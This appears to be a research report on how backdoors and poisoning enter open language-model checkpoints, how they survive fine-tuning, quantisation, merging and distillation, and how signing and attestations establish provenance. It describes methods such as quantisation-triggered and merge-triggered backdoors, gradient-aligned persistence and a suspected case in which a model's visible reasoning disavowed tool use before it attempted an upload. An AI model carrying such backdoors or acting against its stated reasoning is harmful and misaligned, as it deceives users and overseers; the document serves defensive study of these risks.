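Attackers can also edit a model's weights to hide data in them. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. The model's performance hardly changed. The malware was concealed data rather than a weight backdoor, so no trigger made the model misbehave, and another program would have to extract the malware before it could do any harm.

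### The 250-document study

A study by Souly and colleagues contradicts researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text. Such a requirement would protect large models, since they train on more text. The AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the study in October 2025.

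The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

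The hidden behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger. Anthropic explains that gibberish is easy to measure directly after pretraining, whereas many harmful behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, can be measured reliably only after further training.

The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so gibberish scores high. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

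In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest model and the largest, which had 13 billion weights. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training text, a share used in earlier research, the largest model would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length, and the smallest would have required about 7,000 documents.

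A second experiment tested another harmless behaviour, switching from English to German. The researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the proportion of poisoned text. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

### How far the result extends

More clean text gave no protection in these experiments, but the study doesn't show that 250 documents can plant any behaviour in any model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than R1's 671 billion, and producing gibberish is a simple goal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex plan for stealing data. Anthropic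 acknowledges that earlier work found it harder to plant vulnerable code or bypass safety training than to cause gibberish.

Hu and colleagues have since narrowed this gap with poisoned text that taught agents to run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. In most of their experiments, the poison was 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much as in the 250-document study. But their largest model, with 4 billion weights, occasionally ran the command even when the poison was about 500,000 tokens. Teaching a model a harmful action therefore doesn't necessarily take vastly more poisoned text than teaching it to produce gibberish, although the attack may succeed much less often.

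Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. That matters for most applications, which run instruct checkpoints.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on public web pages. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, so that no real site received any poison:

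chance of inclusion = 3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% survive text extraction × 5.5% survive filtering ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. It is still a much larger and more visible operation than writing 250 documents. Anthropic likewise argues that access to the training data, more than the number of documents, was already the attacker's main limitation. Someone who works for the model developer or supplies one of its datasets could avoid most of this difficulty.

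### Whether anyone has done it maliciously

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a malicious weight backdoor in a widely used public checkpoint. Security companies sometimes suggest otherwise. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that backdoored models have "already happened in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration. Verma and Patel list four real-world cases, three of which involve malicious files, prompts or software packages. The fourth, from a catalogue of attacks on AI, involves backdoored models distributed through compromised container registries, but they do not name a widely used checkpoint.

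*The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes a suspected case that emerged in October 2026. In a test run by the AI company Cohere, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was supposed to write a rule for detecting attacks. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools, but then tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. Cohere had isolated the model, and the connection failed. The security company Check Point followed up and found that the upload destinations varied. A backdoor built to steal data would probably use an address its owner controls, so this variation fits an improvising model somewhat better, though it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

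The lack of cases may mean that such attacks are rare. Criminals have easier methods, such as the altered templates in the Mir2k models. A weight backdoor in a chatbot produces only text, so an attacker can make money from it only if a victim supplies the trigger and an application acts on the answer. A publisher that planted one would also risk its reputation and customers.

The other explanation is that attacks have happened but nobody has noticed them. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face did not look for backdoors in the weights, and Hugging Face acted against PoisonGPT only after its makers disclosed what they had done. A victim who sees one wrong answer or one insecure program will probably assume that the model made an ordinary mistake.

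The lack of publicly reported backdoors is strong evidence that they are rare only if people would usually discover and report them, and nobody has measured how often they would. If each backdoor had a 50% chance of becoming public, five would all stay secret only about 3% of the time. If the chance were 1%, even 50 would all stay secret about 60% of the time.

How strongly the lack of known cases suggests that weight backdoors are rare probably depends on the attacker. Criminals who want quick profits have to steal from many people, and the thefts leave traces that investigators can follow back to a model. The lack of cases is therefore reasonable evidence that these criminals rarely use weight backdoors, especially since researchers have caught the same kind of criminal using simpler methods. A state that wanted access to one company could wait for years and use the trigger once, so the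 lack of public cases is very weak evidence about attackers like that.

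## What survives fine-tuning, compression, merging and distillation

Somebody often trains, compresses or combines a checkpoint's weights before they reach an application. Each of these steps changes the numbers that store a hidden behaviour, so it is natural to hope that the behaviour disappears along the way. If it does, a developer who runs an inherited checkpoint without post-training takes an avoidable risk. That argument has three premises:

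- As-is reuse passes on everything in the weights.
- Post-training would remove a backdoor.
- The developer could afford post-training.

An application that uses a checkpoint as is inherits its behaviours almost by definition, because it runs the same weights that the publisher uploaded. But weights can store a behaviour that hardly ever appears when the model is in the form that a developer runs or tests.

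Whether developers can afford post-training depends on what they want from it. Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in agents through pretraining text, reported that clean post-training of their largest model, with 4 billion weights, took about 100 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with about 1,700 for pretraining. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the post-training would cost roughly $300. Its training examples came from public datasets.

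The resulting agent was weak, however, and matched the reference command exactly in only about 12% of test tasks. A company that starts from a raw base checkpoint has to replace all the work that the publisher put into the instruct version, and a small company will probably end up with a worse product. Fine-tuning an instruct checkpoint a little further costs less and keeps most of the publisher's work. Many developers could afford this, at least for small models.

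The argument therefore depends mainly on whether post-training removes backdoors, and experiments have given very different answers.

### Poisoned text followed through to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues tracked a backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. Their hypothetical attacker can only add documents to that text and knows nothing about the later training.

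The researchers then post-trained every model on clean data in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used worked examples of command-line tasks and general instructions. Preference training used pairs of answers, one safer than the other. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for solving tasks whose solutions a program could check. The researchers ran the main experiments three times with different random seeds.

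One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for instance on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. After each stage, the researchers gave the model about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and made 32 tries at each. A try succeeded if the model issued the attacker's command. The 4-billion-weight model gave these average results:

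| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least one of 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one of 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

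The 32-try measure is relevant to an attacker who can wait, because the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure is closer to the risk a user faces on one request, and for the file path even that figure ended at 50.9%.

The rare string worked much less often, and repeated tries helped less than they would have if every request had the same 1.8% chance per try. In that case, 32 tries would have succeeded on roughly 40% of requests. They succeeded on only 10.5%, which means that the backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and not at all on most.

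Clean models never issued the command, even when the request contained a trigger. Poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without a trigger. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor, because the poisoned agents performed about as well as the clean one on command-line tasks, as they had on general benchmarks after pretraining.

Larger models were more vulnerable. For the file path, the final success rate in 32 tries was 13.1% with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. But this trend is based on only three sizes, and the rate for the middle one varied from 24.4% to 83.5% between runs. The results give some reason to expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as these, but they aren't enough to predict a rate for a model a hundred times bigger.

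The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. Documents that stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact, produced the 92.7%, while imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the rule produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a learnt pattern of response but does nothing to correct a supposed fact.

Using less poisoned data sharply weakened the backdoor. In single runs with the rare string, the final success rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at a tenth of that dose. It was 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents, but this slight rise is probably noise.

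### Quiet base checkpoints

The raw base model averaged 30.2% over three runs, but the results varied widely. One run reached 85.0%, another reached 1.3%, and the third was about 4%, inferred from the average. After supervised fine-tuning, all three were above 83%.

Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learnt the finished agent's chat format. It had learnt to associate the trigger with the command, but it seldom gave the command as an answer. Fine-tuning taught it to answer requests, and it then gave the harmful answers as well as the useful ones.

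With this kind of backdoor, a developer who followed the usual advice and carefully post-trained one of the two quiet base models on clean data would have ended up with a far more dangerous model than the one they downloaded. If they had run the base model unchanged, they would seldom have seen the behaviour, at least on requests like those in the test. A half-written script might trigger it more often, because the poisoned documents were ordinary text.

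Most people who use a checkpoint without further training run an instruct version. They are worse off because the publisher's post-training has already brought out the behaviour, and they inherit it at full strength. A company that tested only the base checkpoints might have approved two of the three and then built a harmful derivative from either.

### How much clean fine-tuning removes

Backdoors planted by fine-tuning can respond differently to later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that this behaviour survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration it became slightly more common, which Hubinger and colleagues thought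 might reflect either noise or a more capable model.

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoor into three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, which they used as agents that repair software. The backdoor made the agent upload a file of login details when a particular comment appeared in what it was reading. At first this worked in all 100 test cases. To simulate an innocent developer, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of successful repairs and trained them further by reinforcement learning.

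Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model was tested on 100 cases, so one percentage point is one case. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance.

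More training on the same data helped only slightly, and the 7-billion-parameter model was still at 17% after another 3,100 updates. The rate fell to 2% when the researchers switched to repair records the model had not seen. The new records were of failed repairs, which may also have contributed to the drop.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that fine-tuning on clean data gave almost no protection. They planted a backdoor that made agents send private user information to an attacker, then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded in more than 90% of tasks on a benchmark for customer service with software tools, and in all tasks on a web-browsing benchmark. For web browsing, the clean data was the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed.

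The set-up favoured the attacker, since half of the original training examples for customer service and a quarter of those for web browsing were poisoned. But the share of poisoned examples doesn't explain the difference in results, because half of the examples that Zhan and colleagues used to plant their backdoor also contained the trigger, and fine-tuning still removed most of its effect. The clean data might explain it, at least for customer service, where only 70 of the clean examples came from the kind of task in the test and the rest were general.

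Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, on a model from a related experiment. Three rounds raised the share of customer-service tasks it completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so the model never lost reward for the harmful behaviour. The same is true of most ordinary post-training, because its designers don't know the trigger and can't penalise the behaviour it causes.

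In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used input length as the trigger for a backdoor, so users can set it off by having a long conversation. When the input was long enough, the model revealed the private instructions that an application's developer had given it. After they fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, and the model classified articles as accurately as one without the backdoor.

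| Model and backdoor | Later clean training | Remaining attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line agent, 4 billion weights, poisoned in pretraining, file-path trigger | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 50.9% per try, 92.7% in 32 tries |
| The same with a rare-string trigger | The same | 1.8% per try, 10.5% in 32 tries |
| Software-repair agents, 3, 7 and 30 billion weights | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7%, 20% and 8% |
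| The same agents with a backdoor built to last | The same | 22%, 76% and 36% |
| Customer-service and web agents, 3 and 7 billion weights | Fine-tuning on clean examples | Above 90% and 100% |
| Model that reveals its instructions | Fine-tuning on news classification | About 40% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because some are measured per answer and others per task, where an agent may have many chances to misbehave. Still, clean training did not fully remove any of these backdoors.

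### Why some backdoors outlast clean training

The fourth row of the table comes from a second experiment by Zhan and colleagues, who asked whether an attacker could prepare a backdoor for training that someone else would do later. They began with an approximation of what one step of clean training does to a backdoor:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

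The backdoor loss measures how improbable the harmful response is under the model when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. A gradient shows, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a short distance against the clean gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

The dot in the formula multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the sum is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss, and the backdoor fades. If it is positive, the two kinds of training change the weights in similar directions, so the developer's own clean training strengthens the backdoor.

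In all three models, the sum was negative for the ordinary backdoor, which fits its decline during fine-tuning. The researchers then tried to strengthen the backdoor and make the sum positive by training the models a little further before handing them to the imaginary developer. They used other examples of software repair, without the developer's data. After the same clean post-training, the backdoor succeeded in 22%, 76% and 36% of cases instead of 7%, 20% and 8%.

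The formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict the final rate. But an attacker doesn't need an exact prediction. The attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses another way to make a backdoor last. It leaves the clean training alone and chooses a trigger for which the two gradients align.

Planting the backdoor cut the number of tasks the largest model solved on a standard software-repair benchmark from 101 of 300 to 20. A developer who compared the tampered copy's score with the original publisher's would have had good reason to reject it. The experiments don't show that an attacker could avoid this loss in a model that was already good at the task.

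### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

Some attacks use a processing step as the trigger. The published checkpoint behaves well on any input, and the harmful behaviour appears only after someone compresses the weights or trains them further.

Quantisation can serve as a trigger because it rounds many different weights to the same value. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, give the basic rule:

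stored weight = s × round(original weight ÷ s)

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value that the compressed format can store. If those values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore start with a harmful model and adjust its weights until it behaves well, while keeping each weight close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same number. Quantising the adjusted model removes the adjustments, and the harmful behaviour returns.

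Dardini and colleagues demonstrated an attack that appears after quantisation, using two translation models from Meta. The attack swapped words for friend and enemy in military messages translated from English to Ukrainian. The full-precision models made no such swaps in the tests, but after quantisation up to 85.02% of translations contained them. The messages were artificial and quite uniform, which may have made the attack easier to learn than it would be with real ones.

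Many people use GGUF files, and the most popular quantisation methods for them choose the spacing between rounded values for a whole block of weights together. An attacker therefore can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing the quantised model. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an estimate is enough, in attacks on three language models and nine GGUF formats. In the most successful cases, the quantised model wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision one, inserted the attacker's chosen content 85.0 points more often, and refused harmless requests 30.1 points more often. A single published model could target all nine formats at once.

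The person who quantises such a model can be innocent. A repackager downloads a popular new checkpoint, quantises it with standard software and publishes a faithful copy, which is the first harmful version to exist. Investigators who compared the copy with the original would probably suspect the repackager. But developers who quantise the original themselves get the same harmful model, because the original was built to become harmful when quantised.

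An attacker could also compromise the quantisation software. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier work in which a compromised tool rounded selected weights in the wrong direction. In that case the original checkpoint is sound, and converting it again with clean software would give a different result.

An attacker who publishes a model usually doesn't know which compression method its users will choose. Dardini and colleagues found that a backdoor made for one method sometimes survived another, depending on the model and the number of bits. Switching methods could therefore disable the attack, but it isn't a dependable defence.

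This does not make ordinary quantisation suspicious. A systematic study cited in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM* found that four-bit compression largely preserves a model's trustworthiness, although good task scores can hide some remaining problems. Compression that mostly preserves a model's normal behaviour probably also preserves a backdoor that was already active, so developers can't rely on it to clean a checkpoint.

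### Behaviour that appears after fine-tuning

*Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which fine-tuning itself triggers the harmful behaviour. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of the victim's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the harmful behaviour appears after the simulated round but not before it. The attacker never needs to see the victim's data or send the finished model a special input.

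The researchers tested two of these models by fine-tuning them on four public datasets. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was supposed to start inserting an advertising phrase into its answers. Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights was supposed to start obeying harmful requests, and the researchers compared it with an untampered copy:

| Fine-tuning data | Phi-2: answers with the advertisement | Tampered Llama: harmful requests obeyed | Untampered Llama: harmful requests obeyed |
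|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the tampered Llama looked slightly safer than the original. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it obeyed nearly every harmful request in the test, so a developer who tested only the published file would have missed the problem.

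The advertising attack failed on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues say that the behaviour appears only if it does not conflict with what the user is training the model to do. Tampering also made the models less capable. On a test of school science questions, the tampered Phi-2 scored 66.5%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary instruction-tuned version. That loss is smaller than the software-repair agent's, and users might easily miss it if the publisher presents the model as new, because they would have no original to compare it with.

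The last column matters even if there is no attacker. Fine-tuning on harmless programming examples made an untampered model almost ten times as likely to obey harmful requests. A developer who fine-tunes a checkpoint to reduce the risk of backdoors might therefore weaken its refusals, and would need to retest those too.

### Merged models

A backdoor can survive merging. Averaging the weights of a tampered model and a clean one that share a base halves each change the attacker made, but an attacker who expects this can make the changes strong enough to work at half strength. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) traces such attacks from image classifiers to language models. In one of them, Merge Hijacking, the attacker changes a selected part of a language model's weights so that the merged model still responds to a trigger word.

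Other attacks use parent models that all appear harmless. The same paper describes MergeBackdoor, in which several models without a working backdoor produce a backdoored one when merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes a related attack, TrojanMerge, in which the parent models seem safe but lose their safety training when merged. It needs no trigger word, so a defence that searches for one would find nothing.

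Averaging two models' weights can create a behaviour that neither parent has. Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two weights, as happens when one layer of a model feeds the next. If the weights are 1 and 0 in one parent and 0 and 1 in the other, the product is zero in both. Averaging gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the product is 0.25. A real model combines billions of weights in far more complicated ways, but the example shows why testing each parent separately can't guarantee that the merged model is safe.

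An attack that splits a behaviour between two models works only if somebody merges those two. That is plausible if the attacker publishes both and recommends combining them, but much less so if users choose freely which models to merge. Much of the early work also concerned classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. The evidence that such attacks work on models that write free text is newer and more limited than the evidence on fine-tuning.

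### Distillation

In distillation, a student can learn to link a trigger to a harmful response if the teacher's outputs contain both. Boisvert and colleagues tested a version of this using a clean teacher model that worked with compromised tools and websites. Hidden instructions tricked the teacher into leaking data in some of its recorded work. Students trained on the records leaked data in 100% of customer-service tasks and 92% of web tasks when they encountered the same instructions.

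Filtering out such examples may not prevent a student from inheriting a teacher's traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits from data unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls produced sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect occurred when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

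Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained the teacher, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The teacher then generated 90,000 number sequences containing no names or French, and they trained the student, a copy of the original Qwen model, on those sequences. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. For female names that were not in the teacher's training data, the rate was 20.2%.

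The student therefore learnt part of the condition as well as the behaviour, though much less reliably than the teacher. Its training data was also unusually rich, because at each step it included the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens as well as the number that the teacher chose. In another experiment in the paper, a student learnt an arbitrary mathematical rule from such probabilities but not from text alone. A company that distils a model through a chat service normally receives only text, so it may be less exposed.

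Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student have to share a base:

- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they don't, but that sharing one makes a big difference. With identical small base models, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group. The median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students beat the comparison group, and the median increase was only 0.8 points.
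- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, one from the OLMo family and one from the Qwen family.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues searched many training configurations for any effect at all, and most of the effects they found between unrelated models were too small for a less sensitive experiment to detect. Both studies measured fondness for animals. A backdoor is harder to learn than a fondness because the student must also learn the trigger. Distilling a tampered model into a different family, using data without the trigger, will therefore probably not transfer most of the backdoor.

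It is riskier, and also common, for a company to fine-tune one copy of a model extensively and then distil it into another copy of the same base. If the first copy has a backdoor, the second may inherit some of it. The second copy's recorded lineage would show only the clean base checkpoint, because hubs don't record which model another was distilled from.

### Whether skipping post-training raises the risk

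These experiments used small models, so their results may not hold for the largest ones. The models in the fine-tuning and distillation studies had between 160 million and about 35 billion weights, while the largest open models have hundreds of billions. The effect of size is unclear. Backdoors planted in pretraining survived better in larger models, but the software-repair agents showed no consistent trend. Download records that Longpre and colleagues analysed suggest that many applications run small models, and for those this limitation matters little.

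The experiments also favored the attacker. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew what kind of work the victim's agent would do and which software would run it. Hu and colleagues assumed that the poison had already reached the training set. Every test supplied the trigger, while a real attacker has to wait for it or deliver it. The success rates therefore measure how often an attack works once the attacker has overcome these obstacles, not the chance that an application will suffer an attack.

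Post-training sometimes works well, cutting a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, or to 2% with fresh data. This is a large benefit for any one user but a smaller setback for an attacker with many targets. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing the trigger, an 8% success rate would still give the attacker about 80 sets of stolen passwords.

Developers who skip post-training give up a safety benefit if someone has fine-tuned an ordinary backdoor into an instruct checkpoint and they have plenty of new, relevant data to train on. But further training can also activate a backdoor that was dormant in a base checkpoint until instruction training, or one designed to be triggered by fine-tuning. Developers can't tell in advance which of these a suspect checkpoint contains, so they can't know whether further training would make it safer or more dangerous.

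Post-training is therefore worth doing to improve the product, but it is a poor reason to trust a checkpoint of doubtful origin. Developers should test the model that will run in the application, after all training, merging and compression are finished. Testing a full-precision checkpoint is not enough if customers' phones will run a four-bit copy, because the copy is a different model.

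## Proving where a checkpoint came from

Provenance is evidence of who made a checkpoint, from what and by which steps. Developers often hope that good provenance also means a safe checkpoint, but safety is a separate claim:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are unchanged | A hash from a trusted source | The file was already bad when someone recorded the hash |
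| This party published them | A digital signature | The publisher is dishonest, or a thief signed in its name |
| These steps produced them from these inputs | An attestation, which is a signed statement about how someone made a file | The statement is false, or the inputs were poisoned |
| They are harmless | None of the above | |

Hashes, signatures and attestations build on one another, but even together they don't prove that a checkpoint is harmless. When one of the malicious GGUF files from Hugging Face appeared on Ollama, the matching hashes proved that it was the same malware. The publisher could also have signed the file. Even an accurate attestation could describe a training run that included 250 poisoned documents nobody had noticed.

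### Signing a checkpoint and checking the signature

A publisher can digitally sign a checkpoint with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common format for signing models. One signature covers all of a checkpoint's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

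The format works with several kinds of key. The developers recommend Sigstore, an open-source signing service, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a publisher uses it:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file and writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
2. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as a company's login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
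3. The program signs the manifest.
4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log, whose existing entries nobody can change, and returns proof that the log contains them.
5. The publisher uploads the checkpoint together with a small signature file.

To verify the checkpoint, a user downloads everything and gives the verification program the expected identity and login service. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program first checks the signature, then recomputes the files' hashes and compares them with the signed ones. If someone has altered the chat template, its hash no longer matches, even if the weights are intact.

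Signing the whole manifest also prevents an attacker from mixing files from different releases, because the signature covers which files belong together. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the current weights with an old template that had a known flaw, and every signature would still be valid.

The short-lived certificate means the publisher has no permanent key for a thief to steal. The log entry lets users verify the signature long after the certificate expires. It also lets a company look for signatures it didn't authorise, such as those made by a rogue employee, but someone has to watch the log, and users may download the model before anyone notices.

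The weakest point in checking a signature is the user's choice of expected identity. Whoever ran the account that published `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, the imitation of OpenAI's model, could have signed it with a valid signature. If a user had then copied the expected identity from the imitation's own page, the check would have succeeded. The identity has to come from somewhere the impersonator doesn't control, such as OpenAI's website.

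Ordinary loading includes none of these checks, so the developer has to run them separately. It is best to check the local copy that the application will load, immediately before loading it. Otherwise an attacker could change the files after the check, as was possible with the flaws in the Diffusers library.

### Who signs and who verifies

Some large companies sign their models. NVIDIA signs them just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue, and users can verify them with the company's public certificate. IBM signs models in its Granite family, but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Its instructions give the expected identity (a Granite address at ibm.com) and name IBM's own login service.

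According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), a prototype on Google's Kaggle site signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The site then verifies the signature and displays the result. Publishers have to do almost nothing, which probably matters more for adoption than any other feature.

The two kinds of signature give different protection. IBM's depends on a login service outside the hub, so an intruder who controlled the hub could replace the files but couldn't sign them as IBM. In the Kaggle design, the hub confirms the uploader's identity, so someone who took over a publisher's account could upload a tampered model and automatically get a valid signature. A "signed" status therefore confirms only which account uploaded the model, although OpenSSF says it confirms the model's authenticity.

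Signed checkpoints still seem uncommon. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an earlier study of Hugging Face that found publishers rarely sign their provenance information. There appear to be no public figures on how many users check signatures. The common loading patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found in public code did not check a hash or a model's origin, which suggests that few users check signatures.

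Ordinary software gives some idea of how slowly signing spreads. Programmers have been able to sign commits, which are recorded changes to source code, for many years. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion commits and found signatures on only 17.59%. Of the signed commits, nearly 99% used PGP, an older system in which people manage their own keys, and only 0.02%, or roughly 200,000, used certificates of the kind Sigstore issues. Signing a commit differs from signing a finished product, so the rates for models could be different.

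### Attestations of training

A signature doesn't show how the publisher made a checkpoint. For ordinary software, the in-toto framework produces a signed record of each build step, and another framework, SLSA, defines levels of assurance for such records. A model's publisher could use a similar record to state which training text, code and settings it used.

The record is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an incident in early 2026 involving LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. Attackers compromised a component of LiteLLM's build system and used it to publish a version that stole cloud credentials. An attacker who controls a build system can give malicious products valid signatures, because that system normally does the signing.

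The frameworks also fit models poorly. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the frameworks assume that each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. But repeating a training run gives different weights, and a merged model has several parents. A distilled model depends on both its teacher and the examples the teacher produced. A complete record would also include decisions such as which safety tests a checkpoint had to pass before release. The publisher has to make this record during training because nobody can reconstruct it reliably afterwards.

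Cesarano and Monperrus discuss two ways to make attestations more convincing. In the first, the processor signs a record of the software that ran in a protected part of the hardware. This makes a training history harder to fake, but an accurate record could still describe training on poisoned text. The second is to repeat a training procedure several times, measure how much the results vary, and check whether the published checkpoint falls within the normal range. A checkpoint with a backdoor might also fall within that range if the backdoor changed ordinary behaviour very little. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

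Current model signatures don't include training data sources or hardware details, which Maruseac and colleagues say are planned additions. Sigstore calls trusted provenance a future step, and HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signature format, describes it as "building towards" traceable origins. Sharif has proposed a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer the model gives. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard.

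### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, can also describe models, with fields such as version, licence and parent model. If every application had such a list, developers who heard that a checkpoint was bad could search the list instead of their source code.

A bill of materials is useful for looking up a model's ancestry but is weak evidence of it. Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX record ancestry without verifying it cryptographically. A publisher can sign the list, which proves who wrote it but doesn't show that the list is correct.

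The information needed for these lists is often missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. More than half of the entries for licence and for method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or quantisation, were empty.

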